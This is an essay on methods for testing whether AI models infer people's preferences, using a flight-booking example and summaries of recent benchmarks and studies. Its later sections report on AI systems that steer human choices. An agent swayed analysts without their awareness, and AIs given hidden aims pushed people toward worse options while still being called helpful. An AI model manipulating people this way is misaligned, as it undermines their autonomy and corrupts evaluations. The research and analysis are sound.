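Even with perfectly crossed menus, an AI that assumes everybody wants to fly direct gets Menus 3, 4 and 5 right without any information about our traveller.

The remedy is to test the AI with people who want different things. Suppose three travellers choose from Menu 2, one who likes direct flights, one who likes JetBlue and one who likes expensive flights. An AI that ignores their preferences books the same flight for all three and is right for only one, so the experimenter knows in advance that the no-information baseline is one in three.

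*Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) presents a benchmark of 4,695 items in which an AI agent must use a user's earlier bookings to fill in details missing from a request, such as what kind of car to rent. The benchmark includes only preferences for which no single default would suit everyone. Some users like cheap options and others expensive ones, so an agent that always rents a compact car will choose wrongly for some of them.

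Assigned preferences that few people have, such as a liking for stops, also expose an AI that relies on the average taste, but any AI needs more evidence to learn them. Suppose the AI starts 90% sure that a traveller dislikes stops and 10% sure that she likes them. She then chooses several times between a direct flight and a one-stop flight at the same price. If a stop adds or subtracts one unit of value and β = 1, she takes the one-stop flight 73% of the time if she likes stops and 27% if she dislikes them. If she takes it in the first two rounds, the AI should still give only a 45% chance that she likes stops, so a test at that point would fail an AI that reasoned correctly. If she takes it again in the third round, the AI should give 69%.

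### Stereotypes

An AI may also guess the traveller's preferences from who she is. If it knows she is a consultant, it may book direct flights because consultants are busy, and it will often be right.

*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RealPref, a benchmark that tests whether language models follow preferences that a user revealed earlier in a long conversation. It has 100 invented users with 13 preferences each. Guo, Li and colleagues tried to leave out predictable preferences, such as disliking fast food, because a model could pass using common sense alone. But they had a language model generate the preferences from each user's profile and required the preferences to fit that user, so a model that knows the profile may be able to guess some of them.

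An experimenter can rule this out by crossing profiles with preferences, so that half the consultants want to fly direct and half want to save money, and the same goes for the students. Assigning preferences at random produces this balance on average, but in a small study most of the consultants could still end up with the preference people expect of them.

Crossing also shows how much an AI relies on the stereotype. An AI that works out the preference for 60% of travellers and otherwise goes by the profile will be right every time when the preference fits the stereotype, and 60% of the time when it doesn't. If the two cases are equally common, its overall score is 80%, even though it inferred the preference for only 60% of travellers.

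Experimenters who measure preferences can't assign them this way, but they can change what the AI sees. They can give it the same conversation twice, once with the traveller's real profile and once with someone else's. If the booking changes, the AI is using the profile. This works only if the conversation doesn't also reveal what kind of traveller she is, for instance by mentioning a client meeting.

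### World knowledge

An AI that has read thousands of airline reviews may know which carriers attract which customers, and could use this knowledge to fill in preferences that our traveller never revealed. One way to check for this is to replace the real names with neutral labels. In a film-rating task from BayesBench, Samanta and colleagues replaced each title with a label such as "Item 14" and each genre with one such as "Feature D".

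The researchers used real ratings from the MovieLens database to define four types of viewer. They gave a model the frequency of each type and each type's average rating for each of 50 films. They then showed it a simulated viewer's ratings of those films one at a time, asking along the way which type the viewer was and how the viewer would rate another film. Because the viewer's ratings came from known probabilities, the researchers could calculate the correct beliefs with Bayes' rule.

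They tested seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The table gives the average distance between a model's probabilities and the correct ones, from 0 for identical to 100 for no overlap.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Which type of viewer? | What rating for the new film? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (3) | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Qwen (3) | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen (7) | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Llama (8) | 61.9 | 39.7 |
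| Qwen (14) | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen (32) | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama (70) | 45.4 | 53.0 |

Larger models were generally better at recognising the type of viewer, even though they couldn't know what the films were. Results were similar with the real titles, so knowledge of films doesn't explain them.

The last column is more surprising, because the models that recognised the viewer best were among the worst at predicting the rating. Overconfidence may be part of the reason. In another BayesBench task, larger models often gave probabilities that were too extreme when they predicted coin flips. Viewers of the same type still disagree about a film, so a model that is nearly certain of four stars will be far from the correct probabilities even if four stars is a sensible guess. The comparison is also a little unfair, since the calculation used the full spread of each type's ratings and the models were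 given only averages. Still, reminding the models of the type they had picked improved some of their predictions, which suggests they weren't fully using what they had inferred. These models date from 2024 and are much weaker than today's, so the exact numbers matter less than the method. An experimenter who tests only what an AI believes about a traveller, or only what it would book for her, could miss this kind of gap between inferring a preference and using it.

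Renaming is harder when people talk to the AI. If "stops" becomes "Feature 3", the AI can't connect "I hate layovers" to that feature. Complete renaming therefore suits games in which the AI sees only choices. In a conversation, the experimenter can invent airlines and show the same names to the traveller, so that the AI can't use what it learned about JetBlue but can still use what it learned about stops.

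### The odd one out

Sometimes the answer options give the preference away. One of the invented users in RealPref finds gym routines monotonous and would rather dance at community events. She asks how to stay active, and the model has to choose between

- joining community dance events whenever she feels like it
- taking fitness classes at a gym several nights a week
- following a structured daily workout at home
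- planning a weightlifting schedule and sticking to it.

Three of the four options are routines, so a model with no information about her can guess that the odd one out is correct.

Guo and colleagues checked for this by giving the questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, without the conversations. They also tried a true-or-false version of the questions, about whether one particular option would suit the user.

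| | Guessing | Without the conversation | With only the relevant conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 25% | 56.3% | 96–97% |
| True or false | 50% | 54.6% | 95–97% |

Without any information about the user, the model scored 42% of the way from chance to perfect on multiple choice, but only 9% on true or false. Guo and colleagues suspect that dislikes are the cause, since every wrong option has to contain the thing the user dislikes. Dislikes can't be the only cause, because another of their users prefers traditional inns to modern hotels, and her options are one traditional inn and three modern places to stay, which again makes the correct option the odd one out.

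True-or-false questions mostly fix the problem, but an AI that books flights has to choose from a menu. For menus, the experimenter can instead make sure that no option stands out. The three flights on Menu 2 all differ in carrier, price and number of stops, so none is the odd one out. A menu with one direct flight and three one-stop flights would have the same fault as the gym question, because the direct flight would stand out. Running the test without the conversation will show whether any clues remain in the options. Researchers look for faults in dialogue data in a similar way.

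### Natural menus and conflict items

One objection to these menus is that they are unrealistic. On Menu 2, a United flight with two stops costs $400, while a direct Delta flight costs $300. In real markets, direct flights tend to cost more and certain carriers dominate certain routes. An AI that relies on these patterns may serve the traveller well, so it seems harsh to mark it down for failing on menus she will never see. Unrealistic menus can also change how she chooses. She may avoid the cheap direct flight because she suspects it leaves at 4 a.m., which makes the answer key less reliable.

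The objection is fair if the AI will only face natural menus. Skalse and colleagues note that ambiguity about a reward function is harmless as long as every remaining candidate gives the same result in the intended use. But the intended use can change. For example, if Delta opens a direct route, a menu that was artificial last year becomes ordinary.

The best solution is to use both kinds of menu and report the scores separately. Suppose an AI is right on 92% of natural menus and 45% of conflict items. If one real menu in twenty contains a conflict, it will be right about 90% of the time. If the market changes and two in five contain one, this falls to 73%. Readers can use the two scores to do this calculation for their own market, whereas a single average only describes the mix the experimenter chose. Some conflict items can also come from real listings, where a preferred feature occasionally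 appears on an unexpected carrier. These avoid the complaint about strangeness, although there may not be many of them.

Yoon and colleagues' results show how much an average can hide. They divided their items by how often the missing detail appeared in the user's history. If it never appeared, the agent had to work it out from other kinds of booking, for example by inferring from cheap restaurants and compact cars that the user would want to fly economy. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5 with the user's full history, and again with a method of their own, PREFINE. It replaces the history with a written guess about the user's preference and revises that guess whenever it fails a check against past behaviour. These are the scores out of 100 for requests that came without any other context:

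| How often the detail appeared | Full history | PREFINE |
|---|---|---|
| Several times | 52.7 | 82.3 |
| Once | 48.1 | 76.2 |
| Never | 21.2 | 39.9 |
| Average reported | 40.7 | 66.2 |

PREFINE helped on every kind of item, so the histories contained information that GPT-5 had failed to use. But even with PREFINE, the agent's score when it had to apply a preference to something new was less than half its score when it could copy an earlier choice.

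## Letting the AI ask questions, and checking that it uses the answers

In Yoon and colleagues' benchmark, the agent had to work out missing details from a user's old bookings. An assistant in ordinary use could ask the user for them. When our traveller says "the JetBlue one", for example, the AI can ask whether she would fly with another airline.

Asking questions helps only if the AI notices that it doesn't know why she chose flight B, asks something that distinguishes between the possible reasons, and books differently depending on her answer. If it fails at any of these, it may book the same wrong flight. The experimenter therefore can't tell from a low score on held-out menus whether the AI asked a bad question or ignored the answer.

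### How much a question can tell the AI

Researchers often rate a question by its expected information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce the AI's uncertainty on average. They measure uncertainty as entropy, in bits:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the AI gives to explanation i. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely explanations. The expected information gain of a question q is the entropy before asking minus the average entropy afterwards, with each answer a weighted by its probability:

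EIG(q) = H(before) − Σ P(a) × H(after a)

Suppose the AI gives a probability of one third to each explanation of her choice from Menu 1: she likes direct flights, JetBlue or expensive flights. The entropy of this distribution is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. The AI asks, "Does the airline matter to you?" She says yes with probability one third, which leaves no uncertainty, and no with probability two thirds, which leaves two equally likely explanations and 1 bit of entropy. The average remaining entropy is 0.667 bits, so the question reduces entropy by 0.918 bits on average.

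| What the AI does | Expected information gain |
|---|---|
| Asks "Do you want a pleasant trip?" | 0 bits |
| Asks "Does the airline matter to you?" | 0.92 bits |
| Asks the same, but one answer in ten is wrong | 0.48 bits |
| Shows her Menu 2, and she always takes the flight she values most | 1.58 bits |
| Shows her Menu 2, and she chooses with β = 1 | 0.28 bits |

Everybody wants a pleasant trip, so the AI learns nothing by asking about that. If she never makes a mistake, the AI learns the most from Menu 2, because each explanation leads to a different flight, while a yes-or-no question can provide at most 1 bit. But if her choices are as noisy as in the earlier examples, the AI learns less from watching her choose from Menu 2 than from asking a direct question, even if she misunderstands one question in ten.

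Expected information gain doesn't depend on what the AI will do with the answer. Suppose the AI next has to choose between the two $250 flights, one with JetBlue with one stop and one direct with Delta. If it books Delta without asking anything, it will be right two times in three, since a traveller who only likes expensive flights is happy with either. If it first asks about the airline, it will always be right. Asking "Do you like expensive flights?" also gains 0.92 bits, but the AI will still be right only two times in three.

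### Good questions and poor use of the answers

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2026) used expected information gain to study a cooperative version of the board game Battleship. A Captain has up to 40 shots to sink ships hidden on an 8-by-8 grid and may ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions. A Spotter, who can see the whole board, answers them. In the human part of the study, 42 people played 126 games.

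Spotters sometimes get an answer wrong, and human ones were right about 92.5% of the time. Grand and colleagues therefore used a version of the formula that allows for errors:

EIG(q) = h(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − h(ε)

Here, p is the probability that the true answer is yes, ε is the probability that the Spotter gives the wrong answer, and h(x) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability x. With p = 1/3 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives the 0.48 bits in the table.

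When language models played the Captain, the weaker ones wasted many questions. About 14.6% of GPT-4o's questions and 18.5% of Llama 4 Scout's could not have given them any new information. Grand and colleagues then had each model propose several questions at a time, while a program calculated the information gain from each and asked the one with the highest. This cut the share of useless questions to 1.2% for GPT-4o and 0.2% for Llama 4 Scout.

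Yet the two models' scores rose by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards hitting ships and penalises wasted shots. They improved greatly only when the program also chose the shots and decided when to ask. GPT-4o then went from 0.45 to 0.78 and Llama 4 Scout from 0.37 to 0.76, both above the 0.72 that GPT-5 reached unaided. Their main weakness had been using the answers. GPT-5 did not have this weakness, and help with its questions or its shots made no significant difference. It also asked only about eight questions per game, as people did, while the weaker models used nearly all 15.

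The program could calculate these gains because it could generate boards that fitted everything the Captain had seen. An experimenter who assigns preferences can do something similar. Lin and colleagues' flight game has 390,625 possible preferences, few enough for a computer to check them all when rating each question an AI asks. An experimenter who measures preferences has no complete list of possibilities, so the calculated gain depends on which ones the experimenter thought to include.

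### Noticing what is missing

A Captain in Battleship knows from the start that the ships are hidden, but an AI that has just heard "the JetBlue one" may not realise that it is missing information.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* with 5,251 problems, including logic puzzles and medical cases. Most of the problems were missing a known number of facts. Models could request one fact at a time and had to decide when to stop and answer. Huang and colleagues checked the final answer and also recorded whether the facts a model had gathered were enough to determine it. They call this second measure "final sufficiency", and it shows how well a model asks questions, even if the model then reasons badly.

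On the logic puzzles, models almost always detected that something was missing. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. When they had to name the missing facts in advance, no model named exactly the right set more than 40% of the time with two facts missing, or 20% with three.

Some models also stopped asking too soon. In one test with three missing facts, Huang and colleagues rejected any answer given before the model had asked three questions. Qwen3-30B then gathered enough facts on 53% of puzzles, up from 28%, so it could ask useful questions that it would not have asked unprompted. GPT-5-mini went from 86% to 89%, which could be chance. An AI that stops too soon might learn that our traveller likes direct flights but never ask how much more she would pay for one.

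Later questions tend to be harder than early ones. Huang and colleagues also had models play Twenty Questions, and found that they quickly ruled out most candidates but often failed to separate the last few. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) similarly reports that models with stronger reasoning gained more information per question, especially early on, but gained less as the possibilities narrowed. This matters for preferences because the last few candidates may be the hardest to tell apart. If our traveller has always taken direct flights that land before noon, the AI needs to ask whether she cares about flying direct or about the arrival time.

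These tests used puzzles with definite answers, and a program or a language model supplied the facts, whereas a traveller may not know the answer to a question about herself. Huang and colleagues' results still show why final answers alone are a poor measure of how well a model asks questions. On an older medical benchmark, a Qwen model that couldn't ask anything got 58–69% of cases right from partial information, compared with 86–91% from full information. Huang and colleagues avoided this in their own problems by pairing the same starting information with every possible hidden answer, so that a model couldn't succeed by always guessing the most likely one.

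### The persuasion game

A model can also succeed in a conversation with a real person without finding out what that person wants. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence. In the game it studies, a persuader tries to get another player, the target, to choose one of three proposals.

Each proposal affects three things. In a scenario about AI policy, these are the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The target likes, dislikes or doesn't care about each. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them. Moore and colleagues arranged the effects so that

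- with what she knows at the start, the target prefers proposal C
- if she learns two particular facts, she prefers A, which is what the persuader wants
- if she learns everything, she prefers B.

So a persuader loses by saying either nothing or everything. In one game, the target liked fast development. The persuader could win by telling her that A would speed it up and that C would reduce safety, but not if he also told her that B would increase both speed and trust.

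The persuader sees what the target knows and values in the revealed condition, but has to ask about it or infer it in the hidden condition. Comparing the two conditions separates the ability to discover a preference from the ability to use it.

The first experiment used a "rational bot" as the target. It answered questions truthfully, volunteered no information, and switched proposals only when new facts made another one better under its assigned values. The second experiment replaced the bot with people who had assigned values and earned $1 for each game in which they ended on the best proposal under those values. In the third, people acted on their own values, which Moore and colleagues estimated from a survey. In all three, the persuader was either a person or o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The table shows how often each persuader won.

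| Target | o3, hidden | People, hidden | o3, revealed | People, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

Guessing which proposal the target will choose would be right one time in three, but winning by luck is much harder. Of the nine facts, two help the persuader, two ruin his chances and five make no difference. If he reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating himself, he wins with probability

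(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the second is the chance of then hitting both helpful ones. The product peaks at 7.5%, when n = 6. o3 did no better than this against the bot in the hidden condition.

o3 asked about 4.7 questions per game, compared with 6.1 for people, but it revealed 5.3 facts per game, compared with 2.5. In one conversation, o3 spent three messages praising proposal A for speeding up development and increasing public trust. It then asked what the bot valued and learned that the bot disliked both effects. o3 next argued that faster progress would bring regulation sooner, but that argument could not persuade this kind of bot.

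People did about equally well in the two conditions, so finding out what the bot wanted was not their main difficulty. They had more trouble working out which facts to reveal.

### Winning without inferring

Against people with assigned values, o3 won 51% of hidden games while asking an average of only 0.4 questions per game. Its lead over human persuaders was statistically significant in the revealed condition but not in the hidden condition (p = 0.10).

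To find out how o3 had won, Moore and colleagues calculated what the rational bot would have chosen after each of the hidden conversations. It would have chosen the persuader's proposal in only 2% of them, whether the persuader was o3 or a person, so most of the wins didn't come from picking the right facts for the target's values.

People were easier to persuade than the bot for several reasons. They often said what they wanted without being asked. When two proposals looked equally good, the bot kept its first choice, but a person could switch to the persuader's without losing anything. Persuaders may also have changed what people valued, particularly in the third experiment, where people had no assigned values to follow.

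In their second experiment, Moore and colleagues excluded 182 of the 366 completed games because the target's first choice, made before any conversation, didn't fit the assigned values. In the third, they excluded 224 of 370 because it didn't fit the survey responses. As a result, the 94% figure is based on only 18 games. When they put the excluded games back, o3 still beat people in the revealed condition of both experiments, but in the third, the gap between o3's hidden and revealed results was no longer significant.

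They conclude that o3 shows no evidence of "planning theory of mind", the ability to use an understanding of someone's mind to plan how to change it. They also list other possible explanations for its losses to the bot, such as weak multi-step planning, difficulty with such an uncooperative partner, or errors by GPT-4o, which had to detect which facts each message revealed. In a check of 74 messages from all three experiments, GPT-4o missed 8 of the 34 that a human rater had marked as revealing something.

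For an experiment on hidden preferences, the main lesson is that winning need not mean inferring. If our traveller accepts the flight that an AI recommends, the AI may have understood her, or it may have made a good sales pitch. Testing it on held-out menus, where it has to choose without talking to her, rules out the sales pitch. (In Moore and colleagues' game, a win is even a bad sign for the target, who would have preferred B if she had known everything.)

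The second lesson is that an experiment to test how the AI asks questions needs travellers who, like the bot, answer only what the AI asks. If a traveller explains at once that she hates stops, this helps her, but the AI no longer has to ask about them.

The results for o3 may not hold for today's models, since o3 dates from April 2025. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, some newer than o3, on a related task. A model had to move characters and objects between rooms so that each character ended up with a particular belief, such as that the coffee machine was in the kitchen. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to outperform the 40 human participants, so it seems able to plan around what others know. But the models were told which beliefs to produce and didn't have to ask questions, so the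 task doesn't show whether GPT-5 would do better than o3 in the hidden condition.

### Asking people about their own preferences

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's questions help it predict what people will decide later. In the paper's method, called generative active task elicitation, a language model writes each question after reading the person's earlier answers. A model then uses the whole transcript to predict the person's decisions on new cases.

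They ran it on three tasks with 388 people. The model had to predict which of 16 online articles a person would want to read in the first task, in which of 28 situations the person would think it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread in the second, and which of 54 strings the person would accept as an e-mail address in the third. Each person spent up to five minutes conveying their views and then judged all the test cases.

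Some people answered open-ended questions from GPT-4, some answered its yes-or-no questions, and some judged examples it made up. Others wrote instructions without being asked any questions. For the articles, two more groups judged real examples from a ready-made collection. Li and colleagues measured how much each method raised the probability that GPT-4 gave to a person's actual judgement from its level before any interaction. Methods that raised this probability sooner scored higher.

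Open-ended questions did better than both written instructions and ready-made examples for the articles, better than instructions for the e-mail addresses, and about as well as instructions for the moral question. The advantage was partly speed, since fewer of the differences were significant when Li and colleagues compared only the predictions after the full five minutes.

The e-mail result also depends as much on the instructions as on the questions. Open-ended questions did not significantly improve predictions compared with asking nothing, and the instructions made them slightly worse. One person wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", and later accepted one ending in ".edu". People also tended to overestimate how well their instructions covered their preferences. For the articles, they rated this coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before they saw the test cases and 3.9 afterwards.

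The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of asking. First, people could look back at their conversation while judging the test cases. Li and colleagues told them to go with their intuition if it conflicted with their earlier answers, but couldn't check whether they did. Anyone who tried to be consistent instead would have been easier to predict. Second, the groups differed in more than who chose the questions. People can answer an open-ended question about their hobbies at length, while an example article usually gets only a yes or a no. GPT-4's questions may have done better because they were open-ended, so a list of open-ended questions written in advance might have worked just as well.

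The study mainly used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so these effect sizes are mostly of historical interest. The design is still useful because it tests whether questions help predict a person's decisions on cases that nobody discussed.

### Separating asking from using

Four controls can help an experimenter find where an AI goes wrong. They all use the same travellers and held-out menus, and change only what the AI learns beforehand.

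| Control | What the AI receives | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | The traveller's preference, stated outright | Whether it can use what it knows |
| Fixed questions | Her answers to a list written in advance | Whether choosing its own questions helps |
| Another model's transcript | A conversation that a different AI had with her | Whether the fault lies in asking or in using |
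| Scrambled answers | Another traveller's answers to the same questions | Whether it uses the answers at all |

Suppose two AIs each book the right flight on 55% of held-out menus after talking to the travellers. With no information, each would get 33%.

| What the AI receives | First AI | Second AI |
|---|---|---|
| Its own conversation | 55% | 55% |
| A good transcript from another model | 80% | 57% |
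| Full disclosure | 90% | 58% |

The first AI asks poor questions but uses the answers well. The second can't make a booking that fits a preference even when it knows the preference exactly, so better questions would hardly help it. A single score would not have distinguished the two AIs.

Moore and colleagues' revealed condition is a full-disclosure control. Against the bot, o3 rose from 6% without full disclosure to 65% with it, so its main problem was discovering what the bot knew and valued. In a booking experiment, the form of disclosure matters because a list of preference weights is easier to apply than what people say in conversation. The experimenter can add a version that states the full preference in ordinary sentences.

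Fixed questions are hard to beat when there are few features. If the only features are carrier, price and stops, three sensible questions cover everything, and an AI that chooses its own can hardly do better. To leave room for improvement, the experimenter needs more features than questions, for example eight features and three questions. The fixed questions should also be of the same type as the AI's. One way to do this is to give each traveller the questions that the AI asked somebody else, which are just as well written but don't respond to her answers.

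Li and colleagues swapped transcripts between GPT-4 and Mixtral, an open model. Each model predicted which articles people would choose, working from its own conversations, from the other model's, and from written instructions. The two did about equally well, both at asking and at predicting. But Mixtral tended to fix on one topic. After one person mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction, it kept asking about the genre for more than ten turns. When the person asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked whether running builds resilience for emergencies.

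A newer model doesn't always predict better from the same conversation. Li and colleagues gave the GPT-4 transcripts to GPT-4o, and its predictions about e-mail addresses were weaker than GPT-4's. One person had said that an address need not contain a period after the @ sign, and later accepted "user@domain.edu". GPT-4o predicted a rejection. Li and colleagues attribute the error to the person's "noisy" answer, but the two answers are compatible, because the person had said only that the period was optional.

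Huang and colleagues made a similar swap in Twenty Questions, giving several models the same finished dialogue, and found that stronger models identified the target more reliably. Swaps are biased, however, because an AI asks follow-up questions about what it is uncertain of and stops when it has enough information. Another AI may be uncertain about different things, which the transcript may not cover. This bias may be the reason if every model does best with its own transcripts. It is therefore best to swap in both directions and among more than two models.

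Scrambled answers work best with fixed questions, because every traveller answers the same ones. Suppose we take the conversation of a traveller who likes direct flights and replace the answers with those of a traveller who likes JetBlue. On Menu 2, an AI that uses the answers should book flight D instead of E. If it still books E, it must be relying on something else, such as the first traveller's profile or an assumption that most people like direct flights. Across many travellers, an AI that relies only on the answers should predict the choices of the people who gave those answers as well as it did before the swap.

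The experimenter has to swap whole sets of answers between travellers. Shuffling answers within one conversation could put "no, never" after "Which airline do you like?", and the AI might then do badly only because the conversation makes no sense. The experimenter also has to remove any other remark that reveals the first traveller's preference, such as "the JetBlue one".

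## When the conversation changes the preference

An AI that talks to our traveller may change what she wants. Suppose it guesses that she likes JetBlue and spends the conversation praising JetBlue's legroom. If she then starts choosing JetBlue, the guess has come true. Held-out menus don't fully protect against this. The AI can't recommend flights from menus they never discussed, but if she chooses from those menus after the conversation, her new taste for JetBlue will still affect her choices.

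Suppose many travellers choose between the two $250 flights, a JetBlue flight with one stop and a direct Delta flight. Before any conversation, the AI's guesses match a share a of their choices. It then wins over a share s of the people who disagree with its guess, and everyone who agrees with it stays put. Its guesses now match a share

a + (1 − a)s

An AI that guesses by tossing a coin (a = 0.5) and persuades 60% of the people who disagree with its guess will score 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80%. An AI that persuades nobody but guesses right 80% of the time gets the same score. The first AI can do this without planning to, just by mentioning its guess early and giving reasons for it. But training an AI on such scores would reward it for persuading people.

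Assigned preferences avoid most of the problem, because the payment rule determines the right flight regardless of what the traveller comes to think of JetBlue. With measured preferences, the AI can influence the preferences used to score its inferences.

### Preferences made on the spot

A conversation should have more influence on someone who had no settled preference to begin with. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argued that this is common. On their view, people often construct a preference while they answer a question, instead of looking up one they already have. Their evidence came from pairs of bets like this one:

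| Bet | If she wins | If she loses | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | $4 (99% chance) | −$1 (1% chance) | $3.95 |
| Long shot | $16 (33% chance) | −$2 (67% chance) | $3.94 |

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic showed 173 students six pairs of bets, each with a safe bet and a long shot. The students chose one bet from each pair, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In every pair where they had chosen the safe bet, 127 of the students put a higher price on the long shot. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds, while people who choose focus more on the odds. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that poor incentives caused the effect, but in 1979 they found it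 again with real money.

If the form of a question helps determine the preference, what an AI says before the question could too. It could even affect what people believe they have already chosen. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women and picked the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph and asked them to explain their choice. In some rounds, he used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. People noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time. Many explained a choice they had never made, and some pointed to details, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had.

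Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness. In a later study, they found that people who had received the wrong photograph were more likely to choose that face when they saw the pair again. An AI could have a similar effect. If it tells our traveller that she took flight B because she likes JetBlue, she may agree, think of a reason, and book JetBlue next time. This is a risk for any method that shows people an AI's guesses about them and invites corrections, as *From Weights to Words* does.

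### When only the answer changes

People's answers can also change while the preference behind them stays the same. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) studied this with a driving game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains an AI on people's comparisons.) Players lose 1 point per move, gain 1 for a coin and gain 50 for reaching the goal. Suppose we compare a car that drives three squares away from the goal to pick up a coin with one that drives three squares towards the goal.

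| Route | Points so far | Points lost through poor decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Away from the goal, with a coin | −2 | 5 |
| Towards the goal | −3 | 0 |

The detour earns one coin but adds six moves, three out and three back, so it loses 5 points overall. Someone who wants as many points as possible could prefer either route, depending on whether she judges the points so far or the quality of the driving. An AI that assumes the wrong basis for her judgment will misinterpret her choice.

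In one experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed only the question they asked people, to steer them towards one way of judging. The new wording brought answers closer to the intended preference model, although the effect was statistically significant only for some models and settings. The game's points stayed the same, so the wording affected how people expressed their preferences rather than what they wanted to achieve.

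Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this influence as useful because it makes people's answers fit what the AI assumes about them. In a test of preference inference, an AI can also use it to raise its score. The same traveller may give different answers to "Which flight is better value?" and "Which flight would you enjoy more?" The experimenter should therefore write the test question in advance and use the same wording for everyone.

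### Analysts and donors

Some of the strongest evidence of influence comes from *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin), a trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. Fifty professional analysts used an AI agent to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make four decisions on which experts could reasonably disagree, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield for the money spent, and then recommend whether to expand the programme or end it. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options for the four decisions.

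For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flip. On the four analytical decisions, they went with the agent 86% of the time. Switching the agent to an option's side therefore raised the chance that they chose it from about 14% to 86%. An AI that predicted their decisions by repeating its own coin flips would have been right 86% of the time without knowing anything about them.

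According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed with them, the same rate as in the example above.

Asking participants whether the AI influenced them would have revealed little of this. When explaining their decisions, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The Transmitter describes a similar result for estate agents who valued houses after seeing manipulated listing prices. The prices influenced them as much as they influenced students, but unlike the students, who admitted it, the estate agents mostly denied it.

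The trial has some limits. The coin flip had a smaller effect on the final recommendation, 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming, and Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started. They had also told the agent to take a side, though an agent without this instruction isn't neutral either. KIberblick reports that such an agent settled on the same five options in 91% of runs.

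A donation study from November 2026, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, suggests the opposite. Maier, Wong and colleagues entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

| Whom they talked to | Average donation |
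|---|---|
| AI | £25.80 |
| Another person | £28.30 |
| Nobody | £30.40 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, even though people rated the AI as much more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers. However, a moderate effect is still possible. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% confidence interval for the effect of talking to the AI of about £10 less to £1 more. Maier and colleagues describe the evidence for no effect as weak to moderate.

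### Why the effects differ so much

The instructions given to the AI are probably the main reason. The analysts' agent had to argue for a side, while the donors' chatbot had no instruction to raise or lower donations. The chatbot's suggested donations averaged £36.70, close to the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. But when Maier and colleagues asked the same model to make the decision itself, it gave away the full £97 in all 20 attempts. The chatbot therefore seems to have adapted to the donors more than it influenced them.

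An AI can increase donations when it tries to. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to persuade people to give real money to charity. The share who gave was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with professional canvassers, and those who gave also gave more.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people rate four options before and after talking to an AI about decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy. Some of the AIs had a hidden aim to promote a worse option. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the published results show that a hidden aim shifted preferences towards the worse option by up to 38 percentage points for purchases. Most people still called these AIs helpful. The purchases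 were hypothetical, so a bad choice cost participants nothing.

Stakes and effort may also explain part of the difference between the donors and the analysts. A generous donor stood to lose her own money, while the analysts' farming cooperative was fictional. The donors could type in any amount, but the analysts relied on the agent to write their code, which made it easier for them to go along with it. The analysts may also have had weaker views to begin with. In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one.

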